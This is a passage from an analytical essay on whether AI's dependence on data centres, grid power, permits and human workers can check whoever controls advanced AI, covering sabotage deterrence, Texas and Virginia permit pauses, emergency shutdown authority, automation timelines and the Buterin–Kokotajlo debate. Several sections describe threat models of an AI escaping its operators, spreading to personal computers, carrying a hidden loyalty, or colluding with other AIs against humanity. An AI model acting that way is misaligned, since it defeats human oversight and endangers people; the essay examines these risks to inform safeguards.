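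The outages also put pressure on people with little influence over the dispute. Amazon is an American company, but the buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain, and the disruption was regional. Clancy and Naugle describe no concession by the United States, Amazon or the Gulf states, and no demand that anyone stop developing AI. The strikes may have had more effect on future investment. Clancy and Naugle cite a Guardian article from that March about new doubts that the Gulf could become an AI superpower, as it hoped.

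The threat against Stargate is even harder to interpret. Iran may have been bluffing, feared retaliation or decided that the site was not worth attacking. The lack of an attack is consistent with all three explanations, so it is weak evidence either that Iran had leverage or that the United States deterred an attack.

The Ukrainian strike that stopped work at a Yandex data centre in October 2026 came closer to interrupting an AI developer. But Russia was not close to dominating the world through AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja use Russia as an example of a country with a weak AI programme. Russia had also endured years of attacks on its refineries and factories without ending the war, so losing one data centre was unlikely to change its policy. The strike could still have helped Ukraine if the computers were helping the Russian military.

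### Should data centres be vulnerable or protected?

Mazarr thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that it could not destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to create biological weapons. Both would keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Above all, they would protect and disperse their AI systems and prepare society to cope with disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes discouraging conflict by making American AI more resilient.

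The Cold War provides evidence for both sides of this debate. The American and Soviet governments left their cities exposed to nuclear attack but hid many of their weapons in submarines. Exposed cities gave both governments a reason for restraint, while exposed weapons would have tempted an enemy to destroy them before anyone could use them. Data centres resemble both cities and weapons, because the same chips can serve a country's businesses and its armed forces. As armies come to depend more on AI, exposed data centres will look more like exposed weapons.

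Better protection has dangers too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. It might be especially tempted to attack while the protection was still under construction.

MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier. States would watch the factories that make advanced chips and the concentration of those chips in data centres, which are easier to observe than progress in research. States would then have more time to respond to a violation. But countries would have to give up or postpone many useful forms of AI along with the dangerous ones.

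Mazarr's plan may be better at preventing war, but it would make infrastructure vulnerability a weaker check on whoever controls advanced AI. Protecting data centres from foreign attack also protects an actor that has seized power in its own country. MAIM preserves the check by keeping data centres under threat of attack.

### What would citizens gain?

A check between states could stop one government from dominating the world without making any government treat its own people better. MAIM's red lines concern research that could upset the balance of power. A government could use existing AI models to watch all its citizens without doing any such research.

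The nuclear balance had the same limitation. It may have protected Americans from a Soviet attack, but it did not protect Hungarians from the Soviet government. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not intervene, partly because it feared a wider war.

Preventing world domination would still matter a great deal. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. They rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or some other harmful lock-in as medium if states hold each other back through sabotage, and as high if the United States races to establish sole control over AI. They rate the risk of war as high in both cases. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, but they fit the idea that rivalry makes a single global dictatorship less likely, but not dictatorships within countries.

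Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power. That would reassure a small democracy afraid of foreign domination. It would be less welcome to people under an authoritarian government, because their rulers would keep their place in that balance. The United States would also give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, although a country with such power might not use it that way.

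Rival states might help citizens by slowing AI development, which would give legislatures and courts more time to adapt. They might also stop a faction that had captured its own government and was racing for global power. But they would be acting for their own security, and could accept terms that left the faction in charge at home.

The threat of foreign sabotage can also weaken domestic checks, because it gives a government a reason to keep AI projects secret, take emergency powers over them and treat people who oppose them as a security risk. Clancy and Naugle expect hostile states to amplify local anger about data centres as a cheap way of slowing a rival. Residents with genuine complaints would then find it harder to prove that they are not helping an enemy. Unless governments publish the results, inspections could leave foreign officials knowing more about a country's AI than its own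 voters do.

Agreements between rivals sometimes do more for citizens. In the Helsinki agreement of 1975, the Soviet Union gained acceptance of Europe's post-war borders and promised to respect human rights. It broke many of those promises, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague used them to hold their governments to account. An agreement on AI could include limits on surveillance or protection for workers who report abuses. But at least one government would have to want those terms, and governments that watch their own citizens with AI have little reason to ask each other to stop.

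## Can the same dependence be used lawfully?

A data centre usually needs permission from several public bodies before it can open, so citizens can restrain an AI company without waiting for a foreign government, and refusing permission doesn't cut off anyone's electricity.

| Point of control | Who usually decides | What a refusal stops | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Local officials, sometimes voters | New buildings | A lawsuit, or another town |
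| Environmental permits | State agency | Construction, generators and private power plants | Another state |
| Grid connection | Grid operator and utility regulator | Grid power for new sites | On-site generation |
| Supply contract | Utility, under the regulator's rules | Supply to owners who reject the terms | On-site generation |
| Emergency curtailment | Grid operator | Grid power for sites already running | Backup power |

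Emergency curtailment is the only one of these designed to interrupt a site that is already running.

### How Texas attached conditions to electricity

Local governments in Texas have little power over where data centres go. Counties generally cannot zone land as cities can, according to Collins in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits*. Government Technology reports that municipalities have faced lawsuits after adopting their own moratoria. The state has more power because developers want to connect most large sites to its grid.

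Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, sets conditions on data centers that depend on the grid for power. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, explains that applicants must prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, since a developer may apply in several places for a single project.

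By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the Texas grid, Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Their combined demand was 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. His office announced in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that projects that failed to comply would not be connected. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

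The threat got developers to answer questions. The state's utility regulator had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By November, ERCOT had answers from 93 per cent of the 465 projects it asked, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different, but the jump from 7 to 93 per cent suggests that developers are more likely to answer when their electricity depends on doing so.

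The pause had large exemptions, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". The pause did not apply to operating data centres, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that it also did not cover sites with their own power plants, or more than 150 proposed sites that would use between 25 and 75 MW. El Paso was exempt because it is on a different grid.

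On 21 September Abbott told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. That agency also handles permits for on-site generation, so data centres could no longer escape the halt just by avoiding the grid operator. The order had no fixed end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Campaigners soon found that some construction permits were going through anyway, and the agency said it had suspended them.

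The permit pause ended in mid-November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's findings were due. The pause on grid connections still appeared to be in force on 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Nobody seems to have published a count of projects that the pauses ended for good. ERCOT's figures show that in September it excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first joint study of large users. It conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts, in the top tier and put another 158 in a second tier. Many of the excluded projects would probably never have opened. The head of the utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

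Texas may also use supply contracts to bind sites after they open. In November the regulator's staff proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their connection and a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. The users would also have to report their energy and water use and submit to audits, and ERCOT could give some of their capacity to others in certain circumstances.

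### What Virginia has tried

Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centres can go, so counties and cities decide, according to Virginia Mercury's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Loudoun County has more than 250 data centres. In 2025 its supervisors ended automatic approval for new ones in areas zoned for them, but they exempted 23 that were already in development.

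In November 2026, after several earlier votes on the idea, Loudoun County's supervisors voted 7 to 1 to pause new applications for data centres and electrical substations. The pause was to last 10 months according to Fox 5 DC's *Loudoun County board approves 10-month pause on new data center applications*, but 12 months according to Cornfield (2026), *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. Developers who had already applied could still proceed.

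The county's attorney had warned in July that moratoria were illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). The board therefore relied on a state law that lets local governments delay certain applications. An industry group predicted lawsuits. Loudoun also has a financial reason for caution, since the county and the companies depend on each other. Data centres make up 38 per cent of the county's tax base, according to Fox 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

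Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator in Virginia, has proposed a three-year statewide data center moratorium starting in July 2027. Potomac Local's *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports that the bill would stop local approvals and state permits, including those for grid connections and on-site generation. It would therefore cover the private power plants that Texas exempted in August.

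Perry accepts that the state probably cannot stop projects that already have legal protection, according to WTVR's *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Governor Abigail Spanberger has not supported a moratorium and prefers stricter standards.

### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a slightly different count by Rosebud Consulting, which found 44 approved restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia had counted 47 results for the year by 4 November, 46 of them in favour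 of limits.

Most of these places were small. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on 47 measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, with 77 per cent in favour of limits. The activist group Data Center Resistance estimated that opponents of the measures outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

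Many of the limits are severe for AI. The most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 MW, while the computing equipment at the largest AI campus can draw about 40 times that. Other limits are temporary, some lasting only 180 days. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

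The issue mattered in larger races too. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until Texas passed new laws. But Abbott had ordered a pause himself, and many other issues affect an election for governor.

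New limits may help companies that built early. National Law Review explains that state law often protects approved projects, and that existing sites may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. A controlling actor whose largest campuses were already running might welcome limits that held back its competitors.

### How much AI does a refusal prevent?

The total size of the projects that opponents block overstates the effect on AI. If they block capacity C, a share b of it would otherwise have opened, and a share m of that moves elsewhere, the real reduction is

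C × b × (1 − m)

Suppose opponents block 1,000 MW of planned capacity. If half of it would otherwise have opened, and 80 per cent of that half moves to another state, AI loses only 100 MW.

There is reason to think b is often low. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders observe in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that campaigns work best against early, speculative proposals. Well-funded projects closer to construction can often overcome local opposition, as the developers who sued a Michigan township did. Many of the disrupted projects in the count that The Nation cited may also have been speculative.

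Virginia state senator Glen Sturtevant complained in August that data center developers who felt unwelcome in the north of the state were heading towards his district near Richmond, according to WVTF's *Does Virginia need a moratorium on data center construction and development?* (2026). He wants an indefinite moratorium, and has said there are "49 other states where they can go". Sending developers to other states may be good for his constituents, but it would do little to restrain a national AI company.

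If many states acted together, m would fall. New York already has a statewide moratorium, and Oregon has paused some permits. If the whole country added no AI compute for ten months, it would have about 45 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. A real moratorium would have a smaller effect, because it would probably spare projects under construction, and companies could still build abroad.

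### Using electricity to make AI safer

Some people who work on AI safety want to use energy permits to find out what the largest AI systems are doing and, in an emergency, to stop them. Proposals from 2026 would require very large data centres to disclose their owners and main customers, and whether they would train or run the most capable models. Independent auditors would check the answers. The owner would also have to report major changes later, since the AI inside a building can become far more capable without any change to the building.

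A specialist authority would judge whether a model was safe, because grid operators know little about AI. The site would get electricity only with the authority's approval. Utilities already work this way with ordinary buildings, which often need an electrical inspection before they can connect.

Quebec has a partial precedent. Its public utility, Hydro-Québec, puts cryptocurrency mining in a separate category and can make miners cut nearly all their electricity use for up to 300 hours a year. This power is meant to manage demand, but it shows that a utility can treat computing differently depending on what it is for. The Texas audit shows that developers will answer questions to get a connection, but its questions covered matters such as tax breaks, water, electricity and ownership, not which AI models a site would run.

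A list of who uses the most powerful AI would help regulators, but it would also help a government that wanted to pressure its critics. The proposals therefore call for confidentiality and clear limits on who has to report.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess whether a halt would be technically possible. They see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres, or to monitoring and restricting AI at the level of a whole site. Controls built into the chips are much less ready.

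They also consider emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped its operators' control. They think shutting it down would be relatively straightforward if it were running only in data centres. Officials would still have to work out which ones. Backup power could keep a site running after the utility cut its supply, so the order would have to bind the operator as well as the utility.

Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts, including switching off parts of the power grid. A deliberate blackout would harm the public in the same way as any other, even if the order were legal.

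### Who would hold the switch?

Existing emergency powers are not well suited to cutting off a dangerous AI's electricity. Texas can cut off large users to protect its grid, and the American energy secretary can give orders to grid operators in a declared emergency. But neither power is meant for cases where the grid is working normally and the AI is the danger. New legislation would have to settle who could order a shutdown, what evidence they would need and how long the shutdown could last.

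The 2026 proposals would allow shutdowns only in declared emergencies, or when a competent authority certified that a particular site was probably contributing to a serious threat. Officials would log every order and review it afterwards. Data centres would identify in advance any work that hospitals, banks or emergency services relied on, so that officials could try to spare it.

The number of bodies that have to agree also matters. Suppose two independent bodies, such as a regulator and a court, each have a 20 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the power and a 90 per cent chance of using it in a real emergency.

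| Rule | Chance of abuse | Chance of a shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 90% |
| Both must agree | 4% | 81% |
| Either can act alone | 36% | 99% |

Requiring both bodies to agree to a shutdown gives the best protection against abuse. But a controlling actor could then block any shutdown of its own AI by taking over one of them. If either body could order a shutdown alone, the actor would have to take over both. One compromise would be to let either body order a shutdown for a day or two and require both to extend it.

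### When the government controls the AI

A higher level of government can often override a lower one. Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration has signalled that it is willing to override state objections to AI infrastructure and to use federal land. States can resist through the courts, but a national government that controlled advanced AI might not obey a ruling against it.

Texas shows how much one executive can control. Governor Abbott stopped environmental permits with a letter, and his office restarted them with a notice before the audit he had ordered was complete. The legislature did not vote on either decision. He also appoints the members of the utility commission.

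Abbott was answerable to voters, who removed him three months after he announced the audit. An actor that had abolished elections could use the same powers to refuse electricity to its rivals while approving its own sites. Individual officials or engineers might disobey, as power workers have sometimes done, but they would then be breaking the law. Lawful control of infrastructure is therefore much more useful against a company, or an actor that has not yet taken over the government, than against one that has.

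### Are data centres the wrong target?

Schneier and Sanders worry that AI companies may be happy for their critics to concentrate on data centres. They argue that the companies can tolerate losing many proposals to build them because they are after something much bigger, the value of whole industries such as customer service, software and law. Arguments about data centres distract people from how the companies will use AI in those industries and from the political influence their money buys.

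Schneier and Sanders would prefer regulation and taxation of AI by states, tighter limits on money in politics, and publicly controlled AI systems. They add that smaller models may eventually reduce the need for giant data centres, which would make the centres a less important target for campaigners.

The best reply is that residents can often vote on a proposed data centre, or vote out the officials who approve it, but have no vote on how a company trains its models or which customers it accepts. A reader commenting on Schneier and Sanders's essay wrote that most people they had spoken to saw limits on data centres as "the only knob we have". Schneier and Sanders call opposition to data centres a starting point, so the disagreement is partly about whether campaigners will go on to demand more.

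The demands so far have mostly concerned electricity bills, water, noise and the size of sites. Companies can meet many of them without giving up any control over their AI. A single town would have little chance of winning concessions on surveillance or military use.

Congress could ask for more, because companies couldn't avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for one. That is far short of a majority, and President Trump could veto a bill. But if Congress passed a moratorium, it could demand outside audits of the most capable models, or limits on their use, as a condition of lifting it.

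## Would the check last once AI can guard and supply itself?

Citizens have bargaining power over a data centre only while its owner needs permits, workers or public electricity, and AI could reduce all three needs. It could identify opponents before they organised, guard the buildings, repair the equipment and eventually manufacture more of it. An owner whose AI did all this would need nothing that opponents could withhold.

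As of 2026, no government or company has fully automated any of these jobs. Some are much closer to it than others, so the check would probably weaken in stages.

### Finding opponents before they act

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people. AI could watch every citizen full-time, as Borretti fears, for little more than the cost of the computing.

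Police already use AI to read number plates, match faces and search online posts, but they still miss a great deal, as the Vulkangruppe's long anonymity shows.

A dictatorship might not need much better technology than this. A test that flags hundreds of harmless people for every dangerous one is nearly useless to police who must justify each arrest in court, but a dictator could threaten everyone it flags.

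### Replacing guards who might refuse

The Stasi knew a lot about its opponents, but it still depended on people willing to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig, and the armed units standing by let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how robot soldiers could end this dependence. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robots because tensions with a rival are rising. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. An executive at an AI company could also give the robots a secret loyalty that the army's tests fail to detect.

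Armies are still a long way from this. Russia and Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones, but people pilot most of them. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only remotely controlled drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. Remote operators can still refuse an order, although an army needs fewer of them and they do not have to face the crowd. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would have to become far more capable before it notably increased the risk of a coup.

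Guarding buildings is easier than controlling a population. Some data centres already use four-legged robots that patrol the site and send video to human guards.

### Replacing repair crews

Robots are furthest behind in repair work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, debated their prospects with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software that controls them, while Lee points to clumsy hands, short battery life and frequent breakdowns.

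Breakdowns create new work for people. Suppose a million robots each run for 100 hours a week and then need five hours of human repair. The repairs would take five million hours a week, enough to employ 125,000 people full time, and those people could go on strike. Whoever controls the robots would depend on these workers until robots could repair one another or lasted much longer.

Lee is also cautious because he has seen promising robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even at that price, robots would be cheaper than people only at tasks they can do reliably.

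AI could weaken strikes long before robots can do the physical work. British soldiers could not run Northern Ireland's power stations on their own during the 1974 strike, but an AI system that understood the equipment might have talked them through it. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. Skilled workers would then lose much of their leverage, even though the work would still require people.

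### What would a self-sufficient AI economy need?

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a demanding test of whether AI still needs people. AI systems would pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain their power supply and buildings at first, and later replace and expand everything their chips depend on.

| Work to automate | What people do now | Main difficulty |
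|---|---|---|
| Mining | Operate and repair machinery | The sites are far apart, and each needs somebody present |
| Chip manufacturing | Adjust and repair very complex machines | Much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads |
| Power supply | Run power stations and repair lines | Faults occur in unpredictable places |
| Construction | Build data centres, factories and power stations | Conditions differ from site to site |
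| Robot manufacturing | Build, repair and replace robots | Current robots wear out quickly |

Cotra thinks such an economy might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows that the timing is very uncertain.

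Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI can learn jobs that nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines and skip humanoid robots.

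Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later described three milestones on the path to full automation. Let h be the share of an industry's output that would disappear if all the people stopped working, and m the share that would disappear if all the AI stopped.

- *Adequacy*: h falls below 100 per cent for the first time, so the machines can produce at least something on their own.
- *Parity*: h falls below m, so losing the people does less damage than losing the AI.
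- *Supremacy*: h falls below zero, so output would rise if the people left.

The milestones also show how much a strike can achieve. A strike at adequacy would still stop nearly everything, but by supremacy the employer would prefer the strikers gone.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The physical industries that produce and power AI would follow as companies built enough robots. Every major industry today is still at the starting point, where output would stop entirely without people.

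A controlling actor would not need full self-sufficiency to escape the check. It would need only to reduce the number of essential workers to a group small enough to pay, persuade or coerce. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running. If the number started at 30 million and halved every d years, the time needed to reduce it to N would be

t = d × log₂(30,000,000 / N)

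The number of people would fall to 10,000 in about 12 years if it halved every year, and in 23 years if it halved every two. Falling to one person would take more than twice as long. The decline may be much less smooth, and Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands before robots can do almost everything, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. Still, ordinary workers could lose their leverage well before the last worker is replaced, because the fall from 10,000 people to one would take so long.

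Growth might then accelerate. In an *industrial explosion*, AI and robots build factories that make more AI and robots, which build more factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. The last phase is highly speculative. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this kind of growth, and whether these governments could win the industrial race after losing the race to develop advanced AI.

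### Could AI move out of reach?

AI developers can already spread some of their work across several sites. Google used multiple data centres to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model using computers on three continents. Spreading out protects an actor from losing everything at once, but it requires fast connections and creates more places to guard.

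Running AI in orbit would put it beyond the reach of local councils and electricity workers. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest campus on the ground has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

Size is one obstacle. Solar panels in space can produce roughly 300 watts per square metre in full sunlight, so 1,000 MW would take about 3.3 square kilometres of panels. There is no air to carry heat away, so the satellites would have to radiate it. The power that a flat radiator gives off from both sides is

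P = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ × A

where ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and A is the area of the panel. At 27°C, with ε at 0.9, getting rid of 1,000 MW would take about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators. It would take more in practice, because sunlight would warm them too. Operators could divide this area among thousands of satellites, but they would still have to launch them all and replace the ones that failed.

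An orbital data centre would still rely on chip factories, rockets and ground stations. Foreign governments could also threaten it, since China, India, Russia and the United States have all destroyed their own satellites in tests. Moving into orbit would therefore protect an actor more from its own citizens than from rival states.

### Why the dependence might last

The supply chain for advanced chips is so international that no country could easily automate all of it. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the raw materials come from many countries. An American or Chinese faction with perfectly obedient robots at home would still need foreign suppliers, at least until it had copied decades of their work. But an embargo might take years to weaken the faction at home.

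AI sites are also becoming harder to hide as they grow. This makes inspection easier and lets rival governments see where an actor's power is. It helps citizens much less, because seeing a guarded building doesn't let them influence what happens inside.

AI may help attackers as well as guards, perhaps by doing some of the coordination that GovAI thinks a very large cyberattack on the grid would need. But a controlling actor would, by definition, direct the most capable AI, so its opponents would have to rely on weaker systems or on a foreign government with comparable AI.

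Human skills could also stay valuable for longer than Cotra expects. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests AI may keep improving at tasks with clear scores, such as coding, while people remain better at work that requires learning from a few examples. Borretti thinks that if AI did replace everyone else, the people giving it orders would probably not last long either, because the AI would eventually take over from them.

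### Could widely spread defences keep power divided?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks wider access to defensive technology could stop one AI from dominating everybody. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI that no human really controls fills the land with factories and solar panels, and kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted Buterin's essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

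Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. If AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to protect ordinary buildings by then. He mentions better air filters and rapid detection of new diseases. Such defences might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, even if they only created a good chance that an attack would partly fail.

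Buterin's defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security with systems that the leading AI does not control. The leading AI must be unable to hack all of those systems at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody sees a reason to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments choose local and open-source technology or all buy from one supplier.

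He is more hopeful about hacking. An attacker who had the only superhuman tool for finding software flaws would do a lot of damage at first. If everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. To resist manipulation, people would need AI that was loyal to them and ran on their own devices. This AI could be useful even if it were slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

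Kokotajlo accepts that such measures might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid and computer network that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat a vast robot army built by the world's two largest economies, the United States and China. Kokotajlo also expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their rivals, so there may be no trustworthy second-best AI to build the defences.

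The two sides also disagree about how large a lead has to be. Kokotajlo fears that six months could be decisive. Tom Davidson, joining the discussion, replied that six months matters little if physical equipment takes years to install. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while accelerating growth lets the leader pull away. If two competitors follow the same path and both double every d months, a lead of L months gives an advantage of

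2^(L/d)

| Time to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 8.7 months (AI compute in the year to November 2026) | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The last row is as much a reason to doubt the formula as to worry about AI. Davidson and MacAskill discuss weekly doubling, but they also discuss the limits that natural resources would impose, and growth that fast would surely reach those limits within six months. Even so, Kokotajlo's robot army becomes much more plausible if industry starts to double in months instead of years.

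Dividing AI among several companies may not be enough. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, worried that separately developed AI systems could all have goals their makers did not intend, and might cooperate against humanity. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a deal with people.

Finnveden's worry would be less serious if people kept control of their AI, but Kokotajlo's point about force would apply equally to a human dictator. Buterin's proposal would also protect data centres, including a dictator's, because software without flaws is just as hard to sabotage whoever runs it. Buterin would therefore replace infrastructure vulnerability with a different check, making many people and governments too well defended for anyone to conquer.

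### The timing problem

Outsiders can hurt an actor by cutting off its AI only once the actor relies on AI. But by the time it relies on AI completely, they may no longer be able to cut it off. If r is the share of the actor's power that runs through AI, and x is the share of that AI which outsiders could cut off, they could take away at most r × x of the actor's power.

| Stage | r | x | r × x |
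|---|---|---|---|
| People still do most of the work | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| AI does much of the work but needs people to supply it | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| AI does nearly everything and supplies itself | 95% | 5% | 5% |

I have no evidence for these particular numbers.

 They only illustrate how leverage could rise as an actor comes to rely on AI and then collapse as the AI becomes self-sufficient.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how long the middle stage would last. If Lee is right, AI could run much of a government for decades while people still repaired the power lines, whereas Cotra's view implies that this stage might last only a few years.

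Even in the middle stage, the people with leverage might be unable to use it. Surveillance and armed drones, which could arrive well before repair robots, could let an actor force electricians to keep working. Forced workers often work slowly or badly, but AI supervisors might detect this.

Other checks would probably be weakening at the same time. While courts, elections and unions still work, people have safer ways to restrain an actor than cutting off its electricity. After those institutions fail, interrupting the actor's AI would be easier to justify but much harder to do. In the middle stage, people may therefore do best to use their leverage to win protections that will outlast it.

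### Keeping people necessary by design

Laws can require human approval even when machines no longer need human help. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Armies would buy AI from more than one developer, which would make it harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into all of it. The AI would refuse to break the law or to help anyone tamper with its successors.

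A ruler can repeal a rule more easily than remove a physical need. Thatcher's government spent years and a lot of money reducing its dependence on coal miners, whereas a ruler could abolish a judge's veto overnight by decree. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. But it thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

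Safeguards are harder to remove when several independent groups hold part of the system. Countries could keep the chip supply chain international, so that no government could expand its AI for long without the others. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several bodies regularly renewed permission, although the technology for such controls is not ready. Both ideas would give foreign governments or regulators a dangerous power, and neither would restore ordinary workers' leverage.

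Buterin would have people control more of their own protection, through local security and personal AI. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom. Private communication of this kind could preserve people's ability to organise, which Borretti considers as important as their ability to strike. Kokotajlo would rather govern the development of advanced AI through international coordination, and doubts that defence alone can always work. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armour.

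Keeping people involved would also slow a country's growth in AI compute. If human approvals reduced annual growth from 2.6-fold to 2.3-fold, a rival that started level but didn't require them would have about 44 per cent more compute after three years. Governments that feared falling behind would be tempted to drop the approvals, and companies would press them to. Such rules would be much easier to keep if rival countries adopted them too and could check each other's compliance.
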